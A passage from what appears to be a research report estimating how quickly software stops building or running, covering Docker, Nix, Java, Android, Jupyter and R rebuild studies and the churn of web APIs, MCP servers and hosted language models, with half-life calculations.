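The Java experiments had the fewest materials to build from: the source code, a file listing each project's dependencies, and one set of build tools for every version. For *There and Back Again*, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues downloaded the histories of 100 Java projects in September 2014 and tried to compile every snapshot, meaning the state of the code after each saved change. The projects belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation, and all used the build tool Maven. On average, 38% of a project's snapshots compiled. In 58% of the failures, Maven couldn't obtain a dependency or some other file.

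Nobody knows how many of the snapshots compiled when their developers saved them, so the 38% is not a survival rate. In a project called Oltu, 193 snapshots in a row failed because Maven couldn't download a login library. The developers may have entered a bad reference and taken 193 changes to correct it, or the reference may have worked at the time and stopped working later. Tufano and colleagues could not tell which. Another 18 projects had no working snapshots for a reason unrelated to age. They were parts of larger projects and needed files from the parent project.

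Older snapshots compiled less often. In the median project, 12% of the earliest quarter of snapshots compiled, against 47% of the most recent quarter. The averages are much closer, at 36% and 44%, because the projects varied widely. Qpid Proton, which depended on only two libraries, compiled at all 1,759 snapshots.

In early 2020, a team led by Maes-Bermejo repeated the experiment. They found complete histories for only 79 of the 100 projects, even after searching Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. Of the 22,737 snapshots from those 79 projects that had compiled in 2014, 14,480 (63.7%) still compiled. Over roughly five and a half years, that gives a hazard rate of 0.08 a year and a half-life of about 8.4 years.

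None of the 8,257 snapshots that had stopped working failed with a compile error. In 59% of them, Maven couldn't obtain a file it needed. Both results are what we would expect from environment decay.

The 8.4-year figure is less certain than the large sample makes it seem. Snapshots of the same project share most of their dependencies, so one missing file can break hundreds of snapshots. Among projects with medium-length histories, the median share of snapshots that compiled fell from 36% to under 2%. The 8.4-year figure may also be too high, because many snapshots were already years old in 2014 and the most fragile had probably failed by then, and because the calculation leaves out the 21 projects with incomplete histories.

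Maes-Bermejo's team also tried to build snapshots of 80 other Java projects, all popular and still active in 2020. About 35% of the snapshots with build instructions could be built. Some failures had little to do with decay. For projects using Ant, an older build tool, the researchers always ran a task named "compile", and 8,615 snapshots failed because they had no task of that name. Those snapshots might build with a different command.

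### Docker builds

Besides listing dependencies, a Dockerfile names a base image (the ready-made image from which the build starts) and gives every later step in order.

Malka and colleagues (2026) collected 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub's automated build service between July and October 2023. They left out builds that needed passwords or code from another repository, because they couldn't repeat those elsewhere. Less than two years later, they reran each build in a fresh virtual machine with its original settings, and retried those that failed for temporary reasons, such as a full disk. Of the 5,298 builds, 3,836 (72%) still succeeded.

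If the gap had been exactly two years, the hazard rate would be

−ln(0.724) / 2 = 0.16 a year

and the half-life would be about 4.3 years. The gap was shorter than that, so the hazard rate was at least 0.16 and the half-life at most about 4.3 years, assuming that the remaining builds keep failing at the same pace.

Malka and colleagues also tried to rebuild Docker's official images, which have a reputation for careful Dockerfiles. They rebuilt 106 of 121 images from October 2023, or 88%. That would imply a half-life of at most about ten and a half years, although the estimate rests on only 15 failures.

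Missing base images caused few of the failures in the main sample, at most 43 out of 1,462. Following the usual advice on writing Dockerfiles, such as pinning package versions, made little difference. Malka and colleagues checked which recommendations each Dockerfile followed, and together these explained only about 5% of the variation in whether it still built.

*Dockerfile Flakiness* (Shabani, Alian and colleagues, 2024) includes two examples that suggest why pinning has such a mixed record. One Dockerfile started from the latest version of Alpine Linux and installed some Python packages with pip. It built until Alpine adopted a rule that stops pip from altering the operating system's own packages. Pinning an older Alpine would have prevented this failure. Another Dockerfile failed because it pinned its base image to an old version of the Go language while the libraries it used kept changing,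 until they no longer worked with a version that old.

Shabani and colleagues also measured how quickly Dockerfiles fail. They started with 18,055 from GitHub and kept the 8,132 (45%) that built at the first attempt. They rebuilt the set 32 times between April and December 2023, and 798 (9.8%) failed at least once for a reason the researchers blamed on the Dockerfile or something it relied on. Dependencies caused 61% of these problems, and trouble reaching a server caused another 20%.

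Many of the failures were temporary. Only about half of the 798 Dockerfiles were still failing when the researchers later tried to repair them. The Dockerfiles' half-life would be about five years if every failure were permanent, and about ten if half were.

Both figures are longer than the 4.3 years from the other Docker study, probably in part because the researchers counted different failures. Shabani and colleagues left out failures they traced to a project's own code or list of packages, while Malka and colleagues counted any build that failed. Somebody who needs the software back would want to count the excluded failures too.

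The 45% of Dockerfiles that built at the start cannot be compared with the 72%, because nobody had checked that the other 55% ever worked. The 56.1% in *It's Not Just Timestamps* cannot be compared with it either, for the same reason. Every project in that paper's sample had edited a Dockerfile in 2024, so age probably does not explain most of the failures.

### Android apps and old crash reports

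F-Droid, the catalogue of Android apps, records the exact source version it used to build each app. The apps' libraries come from outside servers, and F-Droid keeps no precise record of the build environment, so Nanni and colleagues had to reconstruct it. They used each app's publication date to choose among four generations of Debian Linux, corrected some of these choices by hand, and ran the matching version of F-Droid's build software. They also relaxed a newer safety check that would have rejected about 300 app versions.

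With all this help, they succeeded with 83.7% of 18,904 app versions. An ordinary user would probably have managed fewer. Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failures, and missing source code another 10%. Roughly half of the apps from about five years earlier could no longer be tested, mainly because they would not rebuild. That suggests a half-life of around five years, if the apps of 2021 were originally no more fragile than today's.

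When an app did rebuild, it matched the original bit for bit 94% of the time. Age had made the parts needed for a build harder to obtain, but it had little effect on the result once they were available.

Nourry and Higo (2026), in *RELAY*, had a much lower success rate. They tried to recreate 14,159 crashes recorded by OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs by running open-source programs on inputs that might crash them, and failed in 9,868 cases (69.7%). Each record identifies a version of a program and an input that crashed it, so the program must have built and run when OSS-Fuzz found the crash. Nourry and Higo had pinned the source code to the right version and used an existing tool that works around some common problems with old builds.

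However, their test was stricter than the others. A case counted as a success only if the researchers completed the whole reconstruction, including building the program and running the recorded input. Faults in the system that ran the experiment also caused some of the failures. When Nourry and Higo later tried to repair 2,451 of the failed cases, 286 (11.7%) built without any repair. If the same share of all the failures was temporary, the true failure rate would be about 62%. This correction is rough because they chose those cases for their repair potential, not at random.

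The sample doesn't represent OSS-Fuzz as a whole either, because most OSS-Fuzz programs are written in C or C++ and the researchers deliberately included a larger share of programs in other languages. They also don't report the failure rate by age, so the 69.7% can't be converted into a half-life.

The failures cluster, with the ten most common kinds accounting for 31% of the 4,513 cases that had detailed logs. When a server that many projects use shuts down, all of their builds can break on the same day.

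### Packages built with Nix

The highest success rates come from Nix. Malka and colleagues rebuilt a six-year-old Nix collection, and all but nine of the 14,461 packages that had built successfully in 2017 still built (99.94%). In a larger experiment, they ran 709,816 builds across 17 collections dating from July 2017 to April 2023, and between 99.68% and 99.95% of each collection still built.

The nine failures from 2017 had varied causes. Three packages failed to build because they didn't recognise the operating system or its kernel. One had a test that relied on a now-expired certificate, and another had a test that seems to fail at random.

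Putting the 2017 result into the half-life formula gives nearly 6,700 years. No software will last that long, and the absurd figure is a sign that the experiment removed the main cause of failure in the other studies. The Nix project's cache supplied each package's source code and prebuilt dependencies, so a failure in one package couldn't spread to the packages that depended on it. The experiments therefore measure how well old packages build when their source code and dependencies are still available.

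### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Software | Known to have built before? | Time since then | Share that still built | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Java snapshots | No | Up to 13 years | 38% | – |
| *It's Not Just Timestamps* | Dockerfiles | No | Unknown | 56% | – |
| Maes-Bermejo | Java snapshots | Yes | 5.5 years | 64% | 8.4 years |
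| Malka and colleagues | Docker builds | Yes | Under 2 years | 72% | At most 4.3 years |
| Shabani and colleagues | Dockerfiles | Yes | 9 months | 90% never failed | 5 to 10 years |
| Nanni and colleagues | Android apps | Yes | Up to 7.5 years | 84% | Roughly 5 years |
| Nourry and Higo | OSS-Fuzz cases | Yes | Varies | 30% | – |
| Malka and colleagues | Nix packages | Yes | 6 years | 99.94% | Not meaningful |

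Even among software known to have worked before, Docker builds less than two years old failed to rebuild far more often than Nix packages three times their age, because the two systems find their inputs differently.

Rebuilding from a Dockerfile usually means downloading whatever files the servers offer that day. Even the base image can change, because the publisher of an image such as "python:3.13-slim" can release a newer version under the same name at any time. The build fails if the new files don't work together or if one of the servers is gone.

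A Nix recipe specifies a build much more exactly. The one for nano, a simple text editor, gives the address of the source code and its hash. If the downloaded code doesn't match the hash, Nix stops. The recipe lists one library, which has its own recipe and hashes, and so on down to the compiler. Nix then builds the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain only what the recipe lists. Without a sandbox, a build can easily come to rely on a file that happens to be on the developer's computer, and nobody notices until the file is missing.

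Malka and colleagues tested this record-keeping separately from the builds. They took 200 Nix collections from 2017 to 2023, covering about seven million packages, and used Nix to recompute exactly what each package needed. The results matched the originals 99.99% of the time, on different hardware and with a different version of Nix.

Even a perfect record can't replace a missing file, because a hash can only confirm that a file is the right one. The Nix project stores its source code and finished packages, which probably explains much of its lead. About 86% of F-Droid's failures came from missing dependencies or source code. If F-Droid had stored all of these, and the builds had then succeeded, the share of apps that rebuilt would have risen from 84% to about 98%.

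That estimate is optimistic, because a missing file can hide other problems. Nourry and Higo found that once somebody has fixed the first error, a build often fails again for a different reason. Even so, storage looks like the cheapest improvement. To be able to rebuild its own software later, an agent could save a copy of every file the build downloads when it works. It would then depend on its own disk rather than on dozens of servers or the Nix project's willingness to keep paying for its archive.

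### An image and its recipe

A failed rebuild is weak evidence about whether a saved image still runs, because starting an image doesn't involve the build servers. The 28% of Dockerfiles that stopped building in under two years may well have left images that work exactly as they did in 2023. Malka and colleagues examined the contents of the old images but didn't run the programs in them, so they couldn't tell how many still work.

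Malka and colleagues compared the packages in 1,096 pairs of old and rebuilt Docker images and found that all the versions matched in only 70 pairs. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages differed in version or were missing from one of the images. Some of these changes will be harmless security fixes, but others could change what the program does, so a successful rebuild can produce a program that nobody has tested. These results contradict papers the team found in its review of the scientific literature, which claimed that sharing either the image or the Dockerfile "guarantees" the same environment.

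Some differences between builds appear immediately. *It's Not Just Timestamps* describes building each working Dockerfile twice with the same tools, and only 2.7% produced identical images. Many of the differences were trivial, such as dates and log files. Adjusting how the build handled timestamps made another 18.6% match.

Saving the image avoids all of these problems, but only for as long as the image exists. The build logs from 2023 showed where 3,620 of the images had been uploaded, but Malka and colleagues could retrieve only 1,541 of them. The other 2,079 (57%) were no longer accessible, so images on public servers had disappeared at twice the rate that recipes had broken. Some of this loss is to be expected, because projects often produce a new image with every change and routinely delete the old ones. Anyone who relies on an old image is safer keeping a copy on a disk they control.

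Unlike recipes, images are large, usually run on only one type of processor, and are awkward to modify. An agent could restart from a saved image for years after its Dockerfile had stopped building, and then need to replace one library inside it. Rebuilding from the Dockerfile would bring back every problem described above. The agent could instead use the saved image as the base for a new one and change only the library, if it could still find a version compatible with the rest of the image.

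## How much published research code still runs

Scientists often publish code alongside a paper and then leave it alone, which makes research code a natural test of how software fares without maintenance. In *Understanding and improving the quality and reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2021) rechecked GitHub repositories they had collected earlier. Only 12.7% had any active development six months after the collected version, and fewer than 3% were active in the six months before July 2020.

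Most published research code fails when researchers try to run it. As with public Dockerfiles, it is hard to tell how much of the code ever worked on another computer.

### From collected files to matching results

The largest studies test Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and the output from the author's last run. Researchers can rerun the code and check whether the results match the saved output.

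For an earlier paper, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel's team collected 1,450,071 notebooks from GitHub repositories created between January 2013 and April 2018. Removing broken files, empty files and duplicates left 1,159,166. Of these, 863,878 used Python and had a clear record of the order in which the author had run the code. The researchers installed the dependencies each repository declared, or Anaconda, a bundle of more than 100 scientific packages, if it declared none. They were able to set up an environment for 788,813 notebooks. Of the 863,878 notebooks, 24% (208,323) ran without an error and 4% (34,836) gave the same output as before.

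The 4% figure is too low, because a notebook that printed today's date would count as a mismatch. When Pimentel and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different set-ups, they ignored trivial differences such as dates and memory addresses, and up to 12% of notebooks matched. That rose to 15% when they also ignored differences between images, but then two different graphs would count as the same. The share that ran at all stayed between 23% and 26%.

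At least 16% of those notebooks seem to be coursework rather than research, judging by words such as "homework" in them. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) searched only code mentioned in papers on PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. They found 27,271 notebooks, of which 22,578 used Python, and tried to run 15,817. They could install all the declared dependencies for 10,388. Of these, 1,203 ran without an error, including 879 that gave identical results. Overall, 7.6% of the notebooks they tried ran, a lower share than in the general collection.

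Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known study of R code, *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*. They downloaded 9,078 R files that researchers had deposited in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, between 2010 and July 2020. They tried each file with three versions of R and counted it as working if it ran in at least one. They then repeated the experiment after using a program to remove file paths that existed only on the author's computer, standardise the text encoding and add commands to install missing packages. The share of files that ran rose from 25% to 40%.

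Both percentages exclude files that hit a time limit, usually one hour, and these made up half of the total. If all of them had failed, the success rates would be 12% and 20%.

| Stage | Pimentel and colleagues | Samuel and Mietchen | Trisovic and colleagues, original code | Trisovic and colleagues, cleaned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,450,071 | 27,271 | 9,078 | 9,078 |
| Attempted | 863,878 | 15,817 | 7,659 | 7,414 |
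| Dependencies installed | 788,813 | 10,388 | – | – |
| Finished or failed within the time limit | – | – | 3,830 | 3,695 |
| Ran without an error | 208,323 | 1,203 | 952 | 1,472 |
| Gave the same output | 34,836 | 879 | – | – |

Success rates are higher when skilled people do the work by hand. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, spent about 650 hours trying to run 100 sets of code and data from papers at a leading software engineering conference between 2015 and 2024. They recreated old operating systems where necessary, including a 2012 version of Ubuntu Linux. They got 40 of the 100 to run in full and another 24 in part. Only 13 of the 40 worked without changes, and 14 reproduced the results in the paper.

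### Code that never worked elsewhere

A deep-learning tutorial on GitHub shows how code can fail without decaying. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, ran the notebook from the top and found that it called a function, softmax, that it didn't define. Yet the saved output showed that the author had run it successfully. Jupyter keeps definitions in memory after a user deletes or moves the code that created them, so the notebook worked for the author but would have failed on the same computer after a restart.

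Nguyen and colleagues ran 42,546 notebooks from GitHub repositories with at least four stars, a rough sign that other people had found them useful. 18.5% of the notebooks worked. Missing packages stopped 23,476 of the rest, and missing files stopped 4,546. The researchers classed 79% of the failures as restorable, meaning the notebook should run in a suitable environment such as the author's own computer. That figure is an estimate, because they based the classification mainly on the type of error message.

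Notebooks failed for similar reasons in the first GitHub study. Of the roughly 656,000 notebooks that Pimentel and colleagues could not run, 39% stopped because Python couldn't load a package, 19% because the code used an undefined name, and 17% because a file was missing or unreadable. In another 11%, the declared dependencies would not install.

Undefined names and missing files have little to do with age, and most of the missing packages probably don't either, because only 14% of the notebooks came from repositories that declared any dependencies. A package the author never listed would have been missing from a stranger's computer on the day of publication. About 11% of the notebooks in the repeat experiment even contained an error message from the author's own session, although some authors may have left one there on purpose.

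Declared dependencies can be unportable too. Pimentel and colleagues looked into why 75,059 installations had failed. In 35% of cases, a required file was unavailable, and in 1%, a package had dropped support for the notebook's version of Python. These two causes could reflect the passage of time, but most of the others could not. Some authors had written dependency files with errors or conflicts, and others had assumed that the user already had certain packages or tools, or was working on Windows or a Raspberry Pi.

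The improvement that Trisovic and colleagues got from automatic cleaning also suggests that age isn't the only reason code fails, since a path to a folder on somebody else's laptop doesn't get worse with time. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers told AI agents to fix six kinds of fault when rerunning published analyses, including hard-coded paths, missing folders and inconsistent file names. Only one of the six, mismatched dependency versions, has much to do with age.

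Recent code is the most useful comparison because it has barely had time to decay. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) tried to run 19 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024, spending up to an hour on problems in each. Two worked and gave the expected results. Another two might have worked with more time or a very large download. Of the 15 that failed, 11 lacked data files and four had package problems.

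The sample was only 19 notebooks, and these researchers required matching results as well as a successful run. Even so, 15 of the 19 (79%) failed, about the same as the failure rates for much older code. If most new code fails when a stranger tries it, a 75% failure rate in old code is very weak evidence of decay.

Unportable code could still matter a lot to an unsupervised AI agent. If the agent installs a package by hand, or writes a script that looks for a file in a particular folder, the fault may not show until the agent has to move to another computer. The agent could find most such faults in advance by regularly installing its software on a clean machine, as Pimentel and colleagues advise scientists to do before publishing.

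### Signs of real decay

Some of the failures do come from changes in packages. Among the notebooks that lacked a package, Nguyen and colleagues attribute 5,970 failures to packages that had been deprecated, packages with a new installation procedure, or private packages that the author had not shared. Only the first two causes are environment decay, but the researchers don't report separate numbers for them.

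As with failed builds, a notebook's first error can hide signs of decay. In one of their later experiments, Pimentel and colleagues used a computer with nearly all the popular packages already installed. Far fewer notebooks failed because of a missing package, but many more failed with errors that typically appear when a library's developers have changed its interface, and the share that ran stayed almost the same. In many notebooks, the missing-package error had hidden a second problem, an incompatible library version.

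The researchers in this experiment installed the newest versions of the packages, which made old code more likely to fail. Trisovic and colleagues had a similar problem, since every version of R installs the latest packages by default. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, a study of ecology papers, also used the newest software unless the original authors had named a version, and counted code as failing if CRAN had removed a package it needed. These tests therefore measure how well old code runs with today's packages.

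Decay can also change results without causing an error. In the biomedical study, 324 notebooks ran but gave different output. Nearly all of them used Python 3.6 or older, while about 93% of the notebooks with identical output used Python 3.7 or newer. Only one of the 324 came from a repository that declared its dependencies. Samuel and Mietchen ran the others with a standard set of packages, whose versions may have differed from those the notebooks' authors used.

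This suggests that older notebooks are more likely to give different results, but the older notebooks were also the ones without declared dependencies, so the two effects are hard to separate. A split this sharp may also come from a few repositories with many notebooks each, since more than three-quarters of the notebooks in the study came from repositories with at least ten.

Decay is easier to see in code that relies on other people's servers. Taverna was a program for linking remote services into scientific analyses called workflows. In *Why Workflows Break* (2012), Zhao and colleagues tested 92 Taverna workflows that scientists had shared online from 2007 onwards. Nearly 80% either failed to run or didn't give the same results, and about half of the failures happened because outside services had changed or disappeared.

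### Does older code fail more often?

The studies that checked found surprisingly little sign that older code fails much more often than newer code. We would expect a large difference if time caused most of the failures.

Samuel and Mietchen grouped notebooks by the age of their repository and found that newer ones did not generally do better. Papers published in 2021, two years before the test, had the most errors per notebook. A repository can be older than the notebooks in it, which would make an effect of age harder to detect, but probably would not hide a large one.

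They had run the same experiment in 2021 on a smaller collection. In that run, 9.5% of the attempted notebooks ran, compared with 7.6% in 2023, while the share with identical results barely changed, from 5.9% to 5.6%. The drop may reflect a different mix of notebooks rather than decay, because the 2023 collection was almost three times as large and most of its notebooks were new. Separate 2023 results for the notebooks in the 2021 collection would be much more informative.

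Trisovic and colleagues could not tell whether older R code had more errors than newer code. They found that R 3.2, released in 2015, worked best on code deposited in 2016 and 2017, and that R 4.0, released in the last months of the study period, generally did poorly. The version of R therefore seems to matter, although they found no significant correlation between R version and year of deposit. Newer code also relied on more packages that could break. The average deposit used about six in 2015 and about nine in 2020, which could have offset some of the advantage of being recent.

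Muttakin and colleagues found that code from older papers was much less likely to still be available for download. When they checked the links in conference papers, 36% of those from 2015 worked, compared with 94% of those from 2024. The share of working links jumped from 37% for papers from 2016 to 77% for papers from 2017. One extra year of decay can't explain a jump of that size, so authors had probably moved to more durable hosts. The researchers ran code from only seven papers published before 2018, too few to show whether older code was also harder to run.

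In 2019, Hinsen and Nicolas Rougier, who edit a journal devoted to repeating computational research, launched the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, inviting scientists to run their own code from papers at least ten years old. Perkel reported in *Challenge to scientists* (Nature, 2020) that entrants had proposed 43 papers, 28 of which had led to written reports.

We can't treat 28 out of 43 as a survival rate, because the entrants volunteered, chose their own papers and could repair the code, and some may have dropped out for lack of time. But they knew what the code needed and often where to find it. Their reports suggest that ten-year-old code is often recoverable by someone with that knowledge, which wasn't available in the large automated studies.

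### How much of the failure is due to time

The error counts allow a rough estimate of how many failures were due to age. In the first GitHub study, about 5.5% of failures showed the clearest signs of decay. Either installation failed because files were unavailable or support for a version of Python had been dropped, or the code called something that a package doesn't contain. The true share is probably higher, since some of the packages that Python couldn't load must have changed or disappeared.

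A high estimate is that decay caused about 32% of the failures in the notebooks that Nguyen and colleagues tested. This includes all 5,970 cases of deprecated, changed or private packages, and every error that a changed interface might have caused, though many of those errors were probably ordinary mistakes. In the sample from Nature, two to four of the 15 failures (13% to 27%) involved package versions, which is within this range.

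So time probably directly caused between a twentieth and a third of the failures. Of every 100 notebooks in the first GitHub study, 24 ran, between 4 and 24 failed because something had changed since they were written, and most of the rest would have failed on anyone else's computer from the start.

The half-life depends heavily on whether we count notebooks that never worked elsewhere. The GitHub study doesn't give the average age of its notebooks, but two years is a plausible guess, since the oldest repositories were about five years old and notebooks were quickly becoming more popular. If all 100 notebooks had once worked, and 24 still did after two years, the half-life would be just under one year. If we leave out the ones that never worked elsewhere, the 24 survivors come from a group of between 28 and 48, and the half-life is between two and nine years.

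The true figure may be towards the lower end of the two-to-nine-year range, because incompatible versions caused many of the other errors in the experiment with preinstalled packages. Still, the range overlaps with the half-lives of roughly four to ten years from the rebuilding studies, where researchers knew that the software had worked before.

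## How quickly web APIs and remote agent tools change or vanish

Those half-lives of several years describe software whose files a careful owner could have saved. The owner of a program that calls a web API can pin the client library, which writes the requests and reads the replies, but not the server code that produces the replies. Yasmin, Tian and Yang point out in *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020) that users have to change their own programs when the provider stops supporting the service.

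### From notice to shutdown

Large providers usually withdraw a service in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page uses "legacy" for a model or interface that no longer gets updates and will probably be shut down eventually. When OpenAI deprecates something, it announces a shutdown date, and existing programs keep working until then. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model is closed to new customers but stays available to existing ones until it is retired. An agent that had to open a new account during that period would lose access before the model was retired.

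Many providers change or remove parts of their APIs without notice. In October 2019, Yasmin and colleagues collected descriptions of 1,368 REST APIs, the most common kind of web API, from a public directory. They found 251 versions in which the provider had changed or removed something that existing programs might use. In 87.3% of these cases, the description of the previous version didn't mention deprecation. The share with proper notice is probably lower than the remaining 12.7%, because the researchers counted any mention of deprecation, even of a different part of the API.

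However, 102 of the 133 APIs with breaking changes belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so the result mostly reflects the practices of one company. A provider can also keep an old version running alongside the new one. Yasmin and colleagues compared the descriptions and didn't check which versions still worked.

When providers announced a deprecation, about 98% of their API descriptions gave no removal date. Only three APIs put a warning in the server's replies, where a calling program could detect it. The rest relied on documentation, release notes and blog posts, which ordinary software can't read, although an AI agent could.

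*To deprecate or to simply drop operations?* (Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso, 2022) examines a much larger sample from GitHub, covering 41,627 APIs whose descriptions had changed at least once. An operation is a single kind of request, such as listing a user's files. Developers had removed operations without first deprecating them in 10,242 of the APIs (24.6%), and had deprecated an operation before removing it in only 263 (0.6%). They later removed only 5.2% of the operations they had formally marked as deprecated.

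The 24.6% figure is probably higher than the rate at which live services break their users' programs. Half of the removals came within ten days of the operation's creation, which looks more like editing a draft than withdrawing a service. Developers also restored 10.9% of the removed operations, typically within two days. Some of these APIs may never have had outside users.

### Remote tools for AI agents

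The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for AI agents to find and use tools. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. Some servers run on the agent's own computer, where the agent can keep a copy as it would of any package. Others run remotely, so their operators can change them or shut them down, as with any web API.

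Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested the remote servers of 1,869 repositories once a week for three months. They found the servers through keyword searches on Smithery, a hosting platform. In week 1, 72.7% were available, and in week 12, 52.0%. The share remaining after 11 weeks (0.211 years) was therefore 52.0/72.7, or 0.715, and the hazard rate was

h = −ln(0.715) / 0.211 = 1.59 a year

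which gives a half-life of 0.44 years, or about five months.

This half-life measures net availability, because servers that came back offset others that failed. We can't use it to work out how many servers had gone for good. The most common errors were "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error", which a computer can return only if it is still switched on. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to failed deployments after incompatible updates. A "Bad Request" reply could also mean that the test left out a setting the server required.

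Some of the 27.3% that failed in week 1 may never have worked. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,630 listings from six MCP marketplaces and rejected about half as invalid or of little value, including placeholders and abandoned projects.

Shorter studies can make servers seem to disappear much faster. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed 464 on 21 July 2026. Three days later, 193 (41.6%) were absent. If that rate stayed constant, the servers' half-life would be under four days, and fewer than one in a million would last 12 weeks.

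Padilla attributes the losses to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished software, automated test runs and servers on developers' laptops. Some of the missing servers may have been restarting, but the second of these scans was the last in the study, so we don't know how many came back. An agent is unlikely to depend on a test server that exists for an afternoon, but a scan counts its disappearance the same as the loss of an established service.

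*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) shows how far off such a calculation can be for server listings in the official MCP registry. On a typical day between late April and late July 2026, about 1.5% of the listings changed. Compounding that rate predicts that 36% would change within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same few servers changed repeatedly. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, while three-quarters never changed.

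Following a fixed random sample for longer avoids some of these problems. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted 1,000 servers from the official registry on 24 October 2026 and again on 24 November. They could reach 960 in October, and 85 of those were unreachable a month later. Six of the 40 they couldn't reach in October were reachable in November.

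Losing 85 of 960 in a month implies a half-life of about eight months, or about 17 months without the single host that accounted for 47 of the losses. Every encrypted connection to that host failed because of a fault on the operator's side, which may have lasted a day or been permanent.

| Study | Sample | Interval | Share still available | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Repositories with servers on Smithery | 11 weeks | 72% (net) | 5 months |
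| Wang and colleagues | Reachable servers in the official registry | 31 days | 91% | 8 months |
| Wang and colleagues, without the failed host | Reachable servers in the official registry | 31 days | 96% | 17 months |
| Padilla | Servers found by internet scans | 3 days | 58% | Not meaningful |

Wang and colleagues also used a looser test, counting a server as reachable even if it responded only with a request to log in. That could explain part of the gap between their results and the five-month figure. A half-life of five to 17 months seems a reasonable guess for a server that an agent has chosen because it works, though none of these studies tracked servers that agents used.

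The registry would rarely help an agent find a server that had moved. Wang and colleagues found 86 servers that returned a usable response in October but not in November. The registry still listed the old address for 78 of them and a new one for only three.

### Tools that change while the server stays up

A server can also stay available while its tools change. Liu and colleagues traced the histories of 515 MCP servers published as npm packages. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%. The packages differed in age, so these figures aren't yearly rates, and many of the modifications were small, such as a reworded description. An agent that runs a pinned copy of a package keeps the old tools, but an agent that uses a remote server gets whichever version the server's operator is running.

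The official registry doesn't record what tools a server offers, so an agent can't look there to see whether they have changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) therefore covers only what the listings contain, such as descriptions, packages and web addresses. In August 2026, the registry had 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those 8,900, 40.6% had kept the same name but changed their description or destination. Most of these changes were to the description and were probably harmless.

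In a more serious change, 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. An agent that had saved the old address would keep contacting the old host until somebody switched that host off. An agent that followed the registry instead would start sending its requests, and perhaps its passwords, to a computer it had never used. The protocol doesn't notify the agent in either case, and Kraishan could not tell routine moves from hostile takeovers.

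Unlike ordinary programs, agents can read a tool's current description before using it. Liu and colleagues tested how much this helps when tools change. They had a language model rewrite the tools on 123 working servers to imitate 11 kinds of change seen in real servers. In one case, a tool for finding train tickets gained a minimum-price setting. They then gave 12 models 201 tasks that each needed several tools, using both the original and the altered servers.

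GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, and removing redundant tools made little difference.

These losses are modest compared with what happens to a fixed script when a tool it calls is renamed. But each test began with an empty history and an up-to-date list of tools. An agent relying on its own old notes or scripts could do worse, because they would still refer to the earlier tools. On the other hand, the researchers had selected tasks solvable with the original tools, which made some decline likely. Both models are also several releases old, and newer ones may cope better.

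### A new version of the protocol

On 28 July 2026, a revision of MCP removed the opening exchange in which an agent's software and a server agreed on how to communicate. Software that supports only one version, old or new, can't connect to a server that supports only the other.

Four months later, in November, the old version was still dominant. Wang and colleagues could tell which versions 549 of their 1,000 servers supported. Of these, 400 supported only the old version, 123 both and 26 only the new one. An agent whose software nobody had updated since before the revision could therefore still connect to 95% of the 549, while an agent whose updated software had dropped the old version could connect to only 27%.

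Server operators were adding the new version slowly. Of 422 servers that had shown only the old version in October and still gave a usable answer in November, 27 had added the new one, 16 of them under a single domain. None had dropped the old version. The protocol's specification sets no date for retiring the old version, so an agent that stays on it is in little danger yet. That could change quickly if a few large hosting companies stopped supporting the old version.

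### Hosted language models

Many agents also depend on a remote service for their language model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, points out that users can't pin a hosted model past its shutdown date, because every request then fails. Requesting a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, only stops the provider from substituting another version before that date. OpenAI will shut down both that version and the plain name "gpt-5" on 11 December 2026.

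The time between the date in a model's name and its shutdown date gives an estimate of how long the model stays available. OpenAI's lists include 20 general-purpose text models with a full date in their names and a shutdown date between October 2026 and April 2027. Their median lifetime is between 19 and 20 months. The shortest is just over a year and the longest about two and a half years.

| Model | Date in name | Shutdown | Available for | Notice |
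|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | October 2026 | 30 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | April 2027 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months | 2.5 months |

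More specialised models can disappear sooner. OpenAI plans to shut down the April 2026 version of its image model gpt-image-2 after less than ten months.

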